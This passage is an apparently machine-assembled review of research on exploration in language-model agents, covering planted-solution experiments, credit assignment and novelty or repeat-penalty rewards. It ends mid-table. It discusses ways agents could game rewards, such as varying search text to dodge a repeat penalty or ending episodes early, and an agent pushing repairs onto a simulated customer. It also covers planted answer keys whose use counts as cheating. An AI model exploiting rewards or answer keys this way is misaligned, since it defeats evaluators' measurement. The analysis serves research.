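Agents can also explore badly when there is little to remember. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent chose which of two peers to delegate to in each of 50 rounds, and one peer was better. In most of the 30 runs, the agent settled on one peer within the first few rounds, even when that peer was the worse one. On the same task, UCB, a standard algorithm that adds a bonus to options with few trials, mostly chose the better peer but still tried the other occasionally.

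*Failing to Explore* (2026) found a similar pattern in search tasks with a limited number of queries. Simple scripted explore-then-exploit strategies beat the language models on every task and at every query limit. When searching for the highest point of a hidden function, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct often found a minor peak early and spent most of its remaining queries around it.

When measurements are noisy, a high reading may be luck, so an agent must also decide whether to retest. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, tested five models in a simulated laboratory where an agent must divide a fixed budget between testing new candidates and retesting promising ones. Three models spent most of the budget on retests. On an artificial landscape, another model trusted single readings, and all five made worse final choices than a basic scripted strategy. The models that retested too much had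 too few new candidates worth trying. Giving them a list of untried candidates reduced the retests and, with real protein data, led two models to much better choices.

### Finding the answer and ignoring it

Reaching the right information doesn't help an agent that ignores it. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents pay attention to what they find by planting complete solutions where the agents would come across them. The researchers call the ability to notice and investigate unexpected but relevant information "environmental curiosity".

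In two of their benchmarks, the solution was a file called "solution.sh" in the agent's working folder. In the third, AppWorld, it was a command that appeared in the help text with a note that it "returns the complete solution to this task". An agent found the solution if the file or command appeared in the output it read, and used the solution if it then issued any command that referred to it. Merely opening the file therefore counted as use. Each model attempted every task ten times:

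| Benchmark | Tasks | Found the solution | Used the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | varied work on a command line | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | bugs and requests from real software projects | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | everyday errands in simulated apps | 91–100% | 0.3–6.3% |

The ranges cover GPT-OSS-120B, GLM-4.7 and a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning with extra training on command-line tasks. Engländer and colleagues did not test Claude, Gemini or the GPT-5 models, so the rates may not hold for the strongest agents.

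On Terminal-Bench, GPT-OSS-120B's success rate rose only from 44.5% to 55.9% when a file containing the solution was present. The model was able to use the solution, though. When instructed to find and run the file, it did so in 95% of attempts and succeeded in 81.7%.

Agents may leave an answer key alone out of restraint, since a developer may want them to solve the task themselves and other evaluations would count using a planted solution as cheating. Engländer and colleagues partly address this possibility. They used GLM-4.7 to check the agents' reasoning in the three turns after each sighting of an unused solution. It found no cases in which an agent suspected a trap, and between 0.2% and 4.9% in which the agent preferred its own approach. In 50% to 99.6% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, the reasoning did not mention the solution.

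These classifications don't completely rule out that agents deliberately avoided the file. The judge had no category for an agent that considered the file off limits, and a trained habit of avoiding answer keys might not appear in an agent's written reasoning. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the solution and then moved on without explanation in 44.6% of the cases where it didn't use it. In another test, a message at the moment of discovery asked the agent to consider whether anything it had seen was relevant, and use rose from 37.1% to 53.3%. The message may have drawn the agent's attention to the file, or the agent may have taken it as permission to use the file.

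Renaming the solution file on Terminal-Bench gave stronger evidence that agents miss solutions through inattention rather than deliberately avoid them. Agents used the solution in 37.5% of attempts when it was called "README.md" and 37.1% when it was called "solution.sh". Programmers put ordinary instructions in README files, so an agent that was avoiding answer keys should have opened "README.md" more often. The evidence for inattention is weaker on AppWorld, where the command was openly called "solution" and the researchers tried no neutral name.

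Some changes led agents to use the planted solutions more often. GPT-OSS-120B used 17.7% of the solutions it found on Terminal-Bench with low reasoning effort and 45.7% with high effort. Telling it to explore and investigate every file raised use from 23.1% to 37.1% of attempts, and raised success on the ordinary benchmark, without planted solutions, from 40.0% to 44.5%. Adding a file-editing tool raised success on SWE-Bench from 46.9% to 50.9% but lowered use of the planted solution from 17.4% to 11.3%. Three attempts to train agents to use planted solutions, with specially prepared examples, did not make them do so more often.

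Engländer and colleagues conclude that finding information is not the main thing limiting agents. *You Know What I Mean* (2026) suggests that it is. Its agents had to find the item that a user was referring to in conversation, and among the stronger models, 70% to 92% of failures happened before the agent had found the right item. Once the item had appeared, the agents chose it correctly 87% to 91% of the time. The two findings are compatible, because the agents in *You Know What I Mean* were looking for a particular item, whereas those in the other experiment had not been told to expect a solution.

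### How training can lock an agent into poor questions

Reinforcement learning that rewards only success can make exploration worse. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) let agents roam through ALFWorld and two other text environments without a task, and measured the share of a set of checkpoints they reached. Training Qwen3-4B with GRPO on tasks reduced its average coverage from 28.5% to 18.8%.

Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, offer an explanation for tasks where an agent must ask for missing information. They divide the agent's work into two parts that can limit each other: action selection, which determines what evidence the agent gets, and belief tracking, which determines how it interprets that evidence.

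Weak belief tracking hides the value of a good question. Suppose that learning a certain fact raises an agent's chance of success from 30% to 80%, as opening drawer 2 does in the knife game. A question that reveals this fact should have an advantage of about 0.5. But if the agent takes in the reply only one time in ten, its success rate after the question is $0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.35$. The advantage shrinks to 0.05, which is hard to detect in a small group of attempts.

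Poor questions, in turn, make it harder for the agent to learn belief tracking. If most replies contain nothing new, the agent gets little practice in revising its beliefs, and training can favour shortcuts that don't depend on the replies. The agent then has even less incentive to ask good questions.

Zou and colleagues looked for this pattern in two tasks. In one, the agent learns a simulated user's preferences by asking the user to compare items. A good question involves a trade-off, because asking whether someone prefers a phone that is both cheaper and faster teaches the agent nothing. In the other, MediQ, the agent questions a simulated patient and then answers a multiple-choice medical question. Rewards rose during training in both tasks, but the questions did not become more informative. They then kept the agents' questions the same but had a fixed rule or a stronger model update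 the agents' beliefs. With this change, informative questions correlated much more strongly with reward, as the first half of the explanation predicts.

They also describe the trap mathematically. Let $I$ be the average amount by which the agent's questions would raise the probability of the true answer if a perfect reasoner processed the replies. Let $C$ be the average sum of all the increases in the agent's own probability for the true answer. When both are small, one training update of size $\eta$ can improve them by at most

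$$\Delta I \le \eta\,\alpha\,C, \qquad \Delta C \le \eta\,(\beta_I I + \beta_C C)$$

apart from terms that become negligible for small updates. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta_I$ and $\beta_C$ depend on the task. The first bound contains only $C$, so if belief tracking is ten times weaker, the limit on how fast questions can improve is ten times lower. The result rests on several assumptions, for example that the harm from bad belief updates does not depend on which question the agent asked. It implies that escape takes many updates, but not that it is impossible.

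The most direct test was to replace every patient reply in MediQ with "Unknown":

| | Real replies | All replies "Unknown" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.25% | 30.50% | 10.75 points |
| After training | 61.00% | 55.50% | 5.50 points |

Training improved accuracy by 19.75 points with real replies from the patient and by 25 points without any replies. The agent evidently learned mostly to answer from the opening description. It also stuck to its first judgement more often, with its consistency score rising from 78.7 to 92.8. The stronger sign of a trap is that its questions did not improve, even though the replies still added 5.5 points to its accuracy. Losing less accuracy without replies would not be a problem by itself, since an agent that gets more out of the opening description has less to learn from the patient.

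### Moving credit within an episode

AREW, the remedy Zou and colleagues propose, gives informative steps more credit and uninformative steps less. After each question, a simple rule assigns +1 if the reply revealed something new, −1 if it did not, and 0 if this is unclear. AREW can also label belief updates. The agent states its confidence in each possible answer, and the label is positive if its confidence in the true answer has risen. This requires knowing the true answer during training.

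If an episode has $P$ positive and $N$ negative steps, AREW changes the advantage of each step as follows:

$$\hat A_t = A_t + \lambda u_t, \qquad u_t = \begin{cases} 1/P & \text{for a positive step} \\ -1/N & \text{for a negative step} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose an agent asks three informative questions and two useless ones, and $\lambda$ is 0.3. AREW adds 0.1 to the advantage of each informative question and subtracts 0.15 from that of each useless one, so the changes add up to zero. It makes these changes even when every attempt in a GRPO group fails and all the ordinary advantages are zero. However, an episode needs at least one step of each kind, so AREW changes nothing if every question is useless.

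A simpler method would add the labels to the reward, as an intrinsic reward does. An agent could then increase its reward just by asking more questions that get a positive label. Under AREW, doubling the number of informative questions halves the credit for each, so the total stays the same. Zou and colleagues report that AREW works better than the simpler method when labels are faulty. They describe AREW as preserving the reward, because the outcome reward and the critic's target are unchanged. But the extra term still pushes the policy in a particular direction, so the agent may behave differently from one that maximizes the outcome reward alone.

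The main experiments compared ordinary PPO with AREW on seven tasks. These are the scores with labels for both questions and belief updates:

| Task | Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | Qwen2.5-7B, AREW | Llama-3.1-8B, PPO | Llama-3.1-8B, AREW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences, 2 attributes per question | 24.0 | 49.3 | 27.3 | 54.7 |
| Preferences, 3 attributes per question | 18.3 | 80.3 | 11.0 | 77.7 |
| Preferences, all 8 attributes | 30.5 | 47.9 | 55.2 | 61.3 |
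| Preferences, all 6 attributes | 32.0 | 44.5 | 6.0 | 54.7 |
| MediQ | 50.5 | 61.3 | 63.5 | 70.8 |
| Troubleshooting, easy | 37.3 | 41.0 | 24.3 | 44.3 |
| Troubleshooting, hard | 21.3 | 42.3 | 31.0 | 49.0 |

The "all attributes" rows show how much closer the agent's estimate came to the user's true preferences, and the other rows give the success rate. Labelling only the questions also beat PPO in all 14 comparisons, though by only 0.4 points in one of them. Adding labels for belief updates raised the score further in 11 of the 14.

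The other two tasks came from τ²-bench, a simulation of telephone-company support. In one task, the agent could operate everything itself, and AREW raised its reward and sharply reduced tool errors. The gain does not come from better information-seeking alone, because some of the positive labels came from the benchmark's evaluator, which indicated when the agent had taken an expected step. In the other task, the agent had to work with a simulated customer. Under PPO, it increasingly got the customer to do the repairs and used its own tools less. AREW counteracted this and raised the average reward from 0.20 to 0.50.

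The gains are large, but a test with faulty labels suggests that individual training runs vary a lot. On the preference task with three attributes, Zou and colleagues randomly flipped a growing share of the labels. The score fell from 80.3 to 40.0 with 10% flipped, rose to 65.0 with 20%, and was still 30.3 with 50%, when the labels carried no information. PPO without labels scored 18.3. All the trained models had 7 to 14 billion parameters, so it is still unclear how strongly the same problem affects larger models.

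### Is any of this curiosity?

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that present agents explore only in the sense of drawing varied outputs from a fixed model. A higher sampling temperature, a search over many candidate answers or a larger memory changes what goes into the model or how a program picks from its output. None of these changes the model's predictions about how the environment works. From earlier research on curiosity in reinforcement learning, they derive five conditions, and for the first four they propose tests that don't require looking inside the system:

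| Condition | What the agent must do | Proposed test |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the environment | predict how the environment will respond to its actions | compare its predictions with what happens |
| Update from interaction | improve those predictions during the episode because of what it observes | check that its errors fall more than those of an agent without the observations |
| Act to learn | choose actions partly because they should improve its predictions | check that it prefers the more informative of two equally useful actions, and stops doing so when the learning signal is off |
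| Retain the improvement | keep what it has learned outside the context window, the text the model can read at one time | clear the context but keep the stored memory, then clear both |
| Choose what to investigate | come up with its own questions | none |

The fifth condition applies only to open-ended work, where nobody has supplied the question. Amayuelas and colleagues illustrate the other four with two agents that study a new material. One generates many hypotheses and tests them in arbitrary order. The other predicts the result of each possible experiment under each hypothesis, runs the experiment that best distinguishes the hypotheses, and uses the result in later steps. Only the second is curious in their sense. They consider this achievable and cite WorldLLM, which keeps written hypotheses about its environment and seeks observations that those hypotheses predict badly. It meets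 the first four conditions, they say, without changing any weights.

One reply is that a language model already learns within its context, since its predictions can become more accurate as observations accumulate in the transcript, even though its weights stay fixed. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this may meet the first two conditions. They argue that it fails the third, because the task drives the agent's choices rather than the prospect of learning, and the fourth, because the improvement disappears when the observations drop out of the context.

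Amayuelas and colleagues make a strong case on the fourth condition for an agent that has only its context, but an agent with a suitable memory, such as a file where it records its findings and rereads them later, could pass the proposed test. The third condition is harder to settle. When the relevant computation happens inside a network, they say the right conclusion is that nobody has demonstrated curiosity, not that the system lacks it. This is weaker than their headline claim that current agents do not explore curiously.

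The third condition also excludes some agents that explore very well. The perfect planner described by Kaelbling and colleagues, for example, seeks information only because it helps earn the task's reward. It has no separate learning signal to switch off, so it would not count as curious.

Amayuelas and colleagues also address the objection that reinforcement learning does change the weights. They answer that it usually does so between training episodes, while curiosity requires the agent to revise its predictions during the current episode. By that standard, an exploration bonus in training can produce an agent that searches better but is not curious after training.

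## How is novelty turned into a reward, and how much does it help?

With the simplest exploration bonuses, a program counts how often the agent has made each observation and gives a larger reward for rare ones. The designer has to decide when to reset the counts and which observations to treat as the same. A text-game experiment from 2018 illustrates why the timing of resets matters.

### Lifetime counts and episodic counts

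Yuan and colleagues built a game called Coin Collector, in which the rooms form a chain with the player at one end and a coin at the other. In the hard version, two dead ends branch off every room on the path. The coin is the only source of reward apart from any bonus. The agents were small neural networks, far simpler than today's language models, and chose two-word commands such as "go east".

They compared two bonuses. The first depends on $n(o_t)$, the number of times the agent has made observation $o_t$ since training began:

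$$r^{+}(o_t) = \beta\, n(o_t)^{-1/3}$$

The second resets the count at the start of each episode and pays only for the first sighting:

$$r^{++}(o_t) = \begin{cases} \beta & \text{if } n(o_t) = 1 \text{ in this episode} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the agent has seen every room about 1,000 times. Under the lifetime bonus, entering any room earns about 0.1. Returning to the room it just left earns almost the same as going on to another, so the bonus does not discourage the agent from moving back and forth between two rooms. Under the episodic bonus, the first visit to a room in each episode earns 1 and every return earns 0, no matter how long the agent has been training.

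Both formulas count only observations. Some older methods count observation-action pairs. Most commands in a text game do nothing, so counting pairs would reward the agent for trying each useless command in each room.

Without a bonus, the agents failed to learn even simple games. The lifetime bonus helped somewhat, but less as the games got harder, while the episodic bonus stayed very helpful. After training on 500 easy games with a shortest path of length 10, agents with the episodic bonus solved almost all unseen easy games with a path of length 30, with no bonus or further training during the test.

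A likely reason is that, throughout training, the episodic bonus rewards the agent for going where it has not yet been in the current attempt. That rule works equally well in a game the agent has never played. The lifetime bonus depends on a record the agent cannot see, and its reward for the same move shrinks as training goes on.

Yuan and colleagues had also hoped that the episodic bonus would teach agents to use their memory. But on hard games, an agent without recurrent memory generalized almost perfectly. It had learned to try each room's exits in anti-clockwise order, which required knowing only its previous command. This strategy works because the maps contain no loops, so the experiment provides little evidence about environments where an agent has to remember where it has been.

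The episodic bonus also never fades, although Caron and colleagues would want it to. The agent always earns some reward for entering another unvisited room, even when it already knows where the coin is.

### A penalty for repeated observations

Dupty and colleagues invert the episodic bonus, giving the agent a small penalty for a repeated observation and nothing for a new one. They want to stop the loops that agents still fall into on ALFWorld after reinforcement learning. In one example, an agent repeats an invalid command and reads "Nothing happens" until it runs out of steps. In another, an agent moves back and forth between the fridge and the microwave, ignoring what it has just read in its written reasoning.

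The program keeps a set $s_t$ of the distinct observations in the current episode and does the following after each action:

1. It compares the new observation $o_{t+1}$ with the set, looking for an exact match.
2. If it finds one, it gives an intrinsic reward of $-\gamma$ and leaves the set unchanged.
3. Otherwise, it gives an intrinsic reward of 0 and adds the observation to the set.

Dupty and colleagues derive this from a more general rule that penalizes any step that fails to increase $I(s)$, a measure of the information in the agent's memory. They use $I(s) = \log |s|$, the logarithm of the number of distinct observations, which grows only when the agent adds a new observation.

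They set the penalty for each repeat, $\gamma$, to 1/40 of the success reward, so a 50-step episode of nothing but repeats loses 1.25 times that reward. With a penalty of 1/10, the same episode would lose five times the success reward, and training became unstable. With 1/100, the agent did no better than without a penalty.

Because the intrinsic reward is never positive, an agent can't accumulate reward just by searching. In the earlier example with a bonus for each new place, an agent could earn more by inspecting the whole kitchen than by finishing the task. Under the penalty, even the most thorough failed search earns at most 0, and a success earns more than 0 if it contains fewer than 40 repeats.

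The penalty also discourages invalid commands of every kind. ALFWorld returns the same message for all of them, so the first failure in an episode carries no penalty and each later one carries a penalty of 1/40, even if the agent tries a different command. Failed commands also leave the world unchanged, so the agent loses no information by avoiding further failures.

### Coverage and entropy

If $D$ of the $L$ observations in an episode are repeats, the agent has made $L - D$ distinct observations and received a total penalty of $\gamma D$. When episodes are of equal length, the agent with the best coverage (the most distinct observations) therefore receives the lowest penalty.

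Dupty and colleagues also relate the penalty to visitation entropy. If $p_i$ is the share of the episode's observations that were observation $i$, the entropy is $H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$. It is 0 when the agent sees the same text every time and highest when every observation is different. The number of repeats limits it on both sides:

$$\log L - \frac{D+1}{L}\log(D+1) \;\le\; H \;\le\; \log(L-D)$$

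In an episode with ten observations, of which six are distinct and four are repeats, the penalty is 4/40, or 0.1 of the success reward. The entropy of the observations is between $\log 10 - 0.5 \log 5 \approx 1.50$ nats (units of entropy with natural logarithms) and $\log 6 \approx 1.79$ nats.

Entropy is at its lower limit when the agent reads "Nothing happens" five times and sees five other things once each. If the agent instead sees four places twice and two places once, the entropy is about 1.75, the highest value the episode can reach because ten observations can't be spread evenly over six texts. Both agents receive the same 0.1 penalty, although the first is stuck and the second has only gone back to four places.

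A single step can be penalized as a repeat and still raise the entropy. If the first agent now returns to one of the five things it has seen once, the entropy rises from 1.50 to 1.54. A new observation always raises the entropy, whether or not it is useful, so a first look at the toaster counts as much as a first look into the drawer with the knife.

### What the penalty changed

To isolate the effect of the penalty, Dupty and colleagues trained two agents from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, using PPO. The agents had the same settings and random seed and met the same training games, but only one paid for repeats. After 100 training steps, both played the same 128 ALFWorld episodes in scenes that were not part of their training:

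| | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that repeat an earlier observation | 61.8% | 36.6% |
| Moves to a place already visited | 68.7% | 42.3% |
| Different places visited per episode | 4.87 | 6.88 |
| Invalid commands after the first, per episode | 10.12 | 5.09 |
| Episodes in which the agent found the target object | 64.8% | 85.9% |
| Episodes in which the agent completed the task | 34.4% | 52.3% |

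The results in familiar scenes were similar, with success rising from 39.1% to 57.8%.

Better searching explains about 11 of the 18 points gained. Without the penalty, the agent completed the task in 53% of the episodes in which it found the object. At that rate, finding the object more often would have raised success to about 46%. The rest of the gain came from finishing the task more often after finding the object. In one game, both agents picked up a mug that they had to cool. The agent without the penalty then kept trying to go to where it already was, and 31 of its 50 steps returned "Nothing happens". The agent with the penalty went to the fridge and finished in eight steps.

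The order of events during training also fits the explanation. Around training step 50, the penalized agent was already repeating itself in only 51.5% of its steps, compared with 66.1% for the unpenalized agent, but both agents had a training success rate of about 21%. By training step 100, the success rate was 49.3% for the penalized agent and 41.9% for the unpenalized one.

This is the best evidence for the penalty, but it comes from a single run per setting. A gap of 18 points over 128 episodes is too large to attribute to the choice of episodes, but it could partly reflect luck in training, which seemed to matter a lot in Zou and colleagues' test with flipped labels. The comparison also stops at 100 steps, when both agents were still far from their final level, so it is unclear whether the penalty leads to a better agent in the end or only speeds up learning.

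### The headline comparison

After 300 training steps, the penalized agent succeeded in 94.0% of ALFWorld episodes, compared with 86.7% for GiGPO and 90.6% for ProxMO, another method for training agents over many turns. On WebShop, it reached 78.3%, compared with 65.0% for GiGPO and 67.1% for ProxMO. Dupty and colleagues took the numbers for the other methods from earlier papers, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the penalty from other differences between the experiments.

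They also trained a GiGPO agent themselves. It succeeded 89.1% of the time in familiar scenes and 82.8% in unseen ones, compared with 95.3% and 94.5% for the penalized agent. This is a fairer test, but the agents still differ in their training algorithm as well as in the penalty. By this stage, both rarely gave invalid commands, but they failed in different ways. In familiar scenes, 72% of the steps in the GiGPO agent's failed episodes repeated an earlier observation, compared with 27% for the penalized agent.

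Dupty and colleagues report inconsistent average lengths for GiGPO's ALFWorld episodes, 32.3 steps in one table and 14.7 in another, although they ran the agents in both. On WebShop, the penalized agent repeated itself in 40.8% of steps and GiGPO in 43.3%. That difference is probably too small to explain most of the penalized agent's large advantage on WebShop.

### Can an agent avoid the penalty without exploring?

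Dupty and colleagues argue that an agent controls its actions but not the text of its observations, so it can avoid the penalty only by reaching a different state. This is nearly true in ALFWorld, where the game builds its replies from fixed templates, but it does not hold in many environments where people would want to use agents.

If a web page displays the time to the second, the agent sees new text and incurs no penalty each time it reloads the page. The clock is formally part of the environment's state, so each reload does produce a new state, but the agent has learned nothing about its task. This is a version of the noisy-television problem, in which an agent keeps finding novelty in meaningless changes.

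A search page that repeats the query in its reply is a more direct counterexample to the claim, because the agent controls the text it reads. It can search for "banana chips", "chips banana" and "banana chips please" and get three different messages saying there are no results. On a command line, it could print a different number at every step. A simulated user who answers the same question in slightly different words also produces new text, even if the agent isn't trying to exploit this.

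An agent that can end the episode itself can also avoid the penalty by stopping, so a lower penalty means wider coverage only when episodes are the same length. In WebShop, an agent that buys the first product it sees has few chances to repeat an observation, and only the task reward discourages it from buying so early.

Dupty and colleagues accept that free-form or noisy text would need a looser comparison, such as one based on embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), but they report no experiments with one. They chose exact matching partly because it needs no similarity threshold. A threshold can cause errors by treating "your order was accepted" and "your order was rejected" as the same, since their wording is almost identical.

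They also say that exact matching can miss repeats but never penalizes a new observation. This is true of the text, but repeated text can still be informative. In the restarted-service example, a second "OK" made the agent more confident that the service was running. If both checks returned identical text, the agent would be penalized for the second. The check would still be worthwhile with a penalty of 1/40 of the success reward, but a larger penalty could teach an agent not to verify its work.

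The agent's prompt lists only the most recent observations and actions, whereas the program checks for repeats over the whole episode. The agent may therefore be penalized for returning to a place that is no longer in its prompt, which gives it little chance to learn which visits to avoid.

### Novelty in the model's own output

Much of the recent work on novelty rewards for language models uses math problems, which have no hidden environment to explore. The model reads the problem and writes a solution, and a program checks the answer. Novelty here means an unusual solution, and rewarding it is meant to stop reinforcement learning from settling too early on a few familiar lines of reasoning.

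Counting is harder here because no two long solutions are identical. In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) first tried to embed each solution, sort the embeddings into cells and count the solutions in each cell. Most solutions landed in the same cell or in neighbouring ones, so the counts did not separate common reasoning from rare. The researchers instead used two signals that training already produces or can easily be made to produce.

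The first is the model's surprise at its own answer. For a problem $q$ and an answer $o$ with $T$ tokens, the bonus is the average negative log-probability of the tokens, which is the logarithm of the answer's perplexity:

$$B_{\text{actor}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(o_t \mid o_{<t}, q)$$

On its own, this would reward gibberish, which is always surprising. The method therefore caps the bonus at a fraction of the task reward $r$:

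$$\tilde r = r + \omega_t \min\!\left(\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\; \alpha B_{\text{actor}}\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ scales the bonus, $\kappa$ sets the cap, and the weight $\omega_t$ shrinks during training. Among correct answers, more surprising ones get a higher reward. If wrong answers have a negative reward, the ones the model was confident about get the lowest reward.

The second signal comes from the critic in PPO. Dai and colleagues give the critic several output heads, train each on a different random part of the data, and use the standard deviation of their predictions as the bonus:

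$$B_{\text{critic}} = \mathrm{std}\big(\hat V_1, \dots, \hat V_K\big)$$

The critic's heads should disagree more where they have trained on less data. Under strong simplifying assumptions, Dai and colleagues prove that this disagreement matches a standard count-based bonus. In practice, the disagreement also behaved like such a bonus, falling during training and staying higher on question sets the critic had not trained on. The program caps this bonus in the same way, at a fraction of the ordinary advantage.

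The perplexity bonus improved average accuracy only when its weight $\omega_t$ shrank over time, and the size of the gain depended on how it shrank. With a constant weight, accuracy stayed at 48.2%. A gradual linear decay raised it to 48.7%, and keeping the weight high at first and then dropping it abruptly raised it to 50.6%.

### Counting with coin flips

*Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates counts without storing any solutions. Its method, MERCI, uses a second network $f_\phi$. Each time a state (the text up to a certain token) occurs, MERCI flips $d$ coins, records the results as a list of +1s and −1s, and trains $f_\phi$ to predict that list from the state. Because the flips are random, the network's best prediction is the average of all the lists it was trained on for that state.

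After one visit, every entry in that average is +1 or −1, and its square is 1. After four visits the entries tend to cancel, and the average square is about 1/4. In general, after $N(s)$ visits,

$$\frac{1}{d}\,\lVert f_\phi(s)\rVert^2 \approx \frac{1}{N(s)}$$

The network gives similar predictions for similar states, so it can estimate a count for text that has never occurred verbatim. Zhang and colleagues flip 20 coins per state to reduce the noise.

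For each solution, the program averages these values over the length of the text, counting only the tokens that pass certain filters, and takes the square root. It then compares the result $B_i$ with those of the other solutions in the GRPO group, whose mean and standard deviation are $\mu$ and $\sigma$, and adds a capped bonus to the ordinary advantage $A_i$:

$$E_i = \max\!\left(0, \frac{B_i - \mu}{\sigma}\right), \qquad A_i^{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} \min\big(A_i + \gamma E_i,\ (1+\alpha)A_i\big) & \text{if } A_i \ge 0 \\ \min\big(A_i + \gamma E_i,\ (1-\alpha)A_i\big) & \text{if } A_i < 0 \end{cases}$$

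In this formula, $\gamma$ is the weight of the bonus and $\alpha$ is 0.5. If one solution in a group of eight is correct, its advantage of 2.65 can rise to at most 3.98. A wrong solution's advantage can rise from −0.38 to at most −0.19, so the bonus never makes training encourage a wrong answer.

The filters matter as much as the counting. They keep only the highest values in each solution, discard isolated peaks, and remove material that does not help solve the problem, such as meaningless repetition, rare characters and code that never runs. Without this last filter, average accuracy fell to 38.9%, below the 40.5% that Zhang and colleagues got from GRPO with no bonus. The count alone did not reliably identify useful novelty, and a person had to specify what to exclude.

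MERCI also improved a model that translates questions into database queries. On Spider, a set of databases not used in its training, single-answer accuracy rose from 74.7% under GRPO to 78.0%. But training reduced the variety of the model's answers. Before training, the model found a correct query in at least one of 16 attempts for 94.6% of questions, compared with 82.9% after GRPO and 85.6% with MERCI, so the bonus recovered about a quarter of the loss.

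### Rewarding only correct novelty

The third method, by Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, gives no bonus to wrong answers. It computes an embedding $z$ of each solution and compares it with the embeddings $z'$ of other solutions to the same problem:

$$r_{\text{int}} = \begin{cases} 1 - \max_{z'} \cos(z, z') & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The cosine is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and lower for less similar ones. A correct solution earns a bonus of 0.1 if its closest match has a similarity of 0.9, and 0.4 if the similarity is 0.6. The program adds this bonus to the advantage after GRPO has normalized the task rewards, so it still provides a training signal when all the solutions in a group are correct and GRPO alone would provide none.

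Embeddings didn't work for Dai and colleagues but did in ExTra, perhaps because ExTra compares solutions to a single problem on a continuous scale, where small differences still count, instead of sorting embeddings into cells. Hu and colleagues tested two other measures of novelty in the same system. Accuracy was 52.0% with embeddings, 51.0% with unusual four-word sequences, and 49.4% with the model's surprise. Embeddings had a larger advantage in the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts, which was 73.2%, compared with 68.2% for four-word sequences and 67.9% for surprise.

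ExTra also restarts hard problems from a promising partial solution. Restarting alone raised accuracy by only 0.9 points, so most of the improvement came from the novelty bonus. But multiplying the bonus by five reduced accuracy from 52.0% to 41.6%, below the 47.1% of ordinary GRPO.

The main result for each of the three methods is its average accuracy over several sets of math problems. Each method was tested on its own sets, so only the two figures in the same row are comparable. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that keeps sampling until a group contains both right and wrong answers.

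| Bonus | Model | Without bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDE, surprise, with GRPO | Qwen3-4B-Base | 48.2% | 50.6% |
| CDE, 16 critic heads, with PPO | Qwen3-4B-Base | 46.5% | 48.6% |
| MERCI, with GRPO | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 40.5% | 42.2% |
| MERCI, with DAPO | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 42.2% | 44.9% |
| ExTra, novelty bonus only, with GRPO | Qwen3-1.7B | 47.1% | 51.1% |

The gains are consistent but small, between 1.7 and 4 points. When Hu and colleagues repeated their experiment on a second model, Nemotron-1.5B, the full method raised accuracy by only 1.0 point, from 57.9% to 58.9%.

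### From mathematics to hidden environments

These bonuses would do little for an agent that has never succeeded. ExTra gives no bonus when every answer in a group is wrong. MERCI caps its bonus at a multiple of the ordinary advantage, which is zero for every answer in such a group, so its bonus is zero too. CDE's surprise bonus also vanishes if a wrong answer earns 0. If a wrong answer earns −1, the bonus remains, but GRPO magnifies small differences in a failed group, so the most surprising wrong answer may get the highest advantage and be reinforced. The duplicate-observation penalty has no such cap and can teach an agent that has not yet succeeded to stop looping.

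A more basic problem is that an unusual output may not lead to an unusual observation. A bonus for surprising outputs would favour "Wash the toaster with the lamp", which returns "Nothing happens", over the predictable command "Open drawer 2", which may reveal the knife. In their survey of reinforcement learning for language models, Yang and colleagues similarly warn that a model trained with CDE can raise its novelty score by writing incoherent text. They also describe methods that reward the model for being certain, so researchers disagree on whether surprise should earn a bonus or a penalty.

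Another limitation of MERCI, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, is that its derivation covers only self-contained tasks. Uncertainty about the value of an action normally has two sources: what reward it will bring, and what will happen next. When a model writes a solution, the next state is simply the old text plus one token, so only the uncertainty about reward remains. The derivation depends on this certainty about the next state, which an agent in front of a closed drawer doesn't have.

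Critic disagreement may be the easiest of these signals to transfer. An agent's critic takes the whole transcript as input, including the observations, so its heads' value estimates could differ for an unfamiliar room as well as for an unfamiliar argument. But this disagreement does not measure what the agent would learn by looking around, and Dai and colleagues tested the idea only on mathematics. Yang and colleagues found no study that compares the existing novelty rewards on a shared benchmark.

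## How does a reward for reducing uncertainty about hidden facts work?

An information-gain reward measures how much an observation changes the agent's belief about the fact it needs. Novelty is a poor guide to this. In the knife game, the message that drawer 1 is empty reads like many others, but the agent is rewarded for it because it rules out one of the few places where the knife could be. A first look at the toaster is new but earns no reward because it tells the agent nothing about where the knife is.

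The difference matters even more when observations are partly random. Caron and colleagues separate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and shrinks as the agent learns, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the environment. A bonus for wrong predictions rewards both, so it is vulnerable to the noisy-television problem. Information gain excludes the randomness, because the agent learns nothing about anything else from seeing a random number.

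### Measuring what an observation teaches

The entropy formula that Dupty and colleagues apply to an agent's observations also measures the uncertainty in a belief, with the probabilities of the possible answers in place of the observations' shares. The information gain of an observation is the drop in entropy from the old belief $b$ to the new belief $b'$:

$$\mathrm{IG} = H(b) - H(b')$$

Consider again the agent that gives each of three drawers a probability of 1/4 and each of three cabinets 1/12. Its entropy is 1.66 nats, and its options compare as follows:

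| Action | Chance of finding the knife | Gain if found | Gain if not found | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 1/4 | 1.66 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
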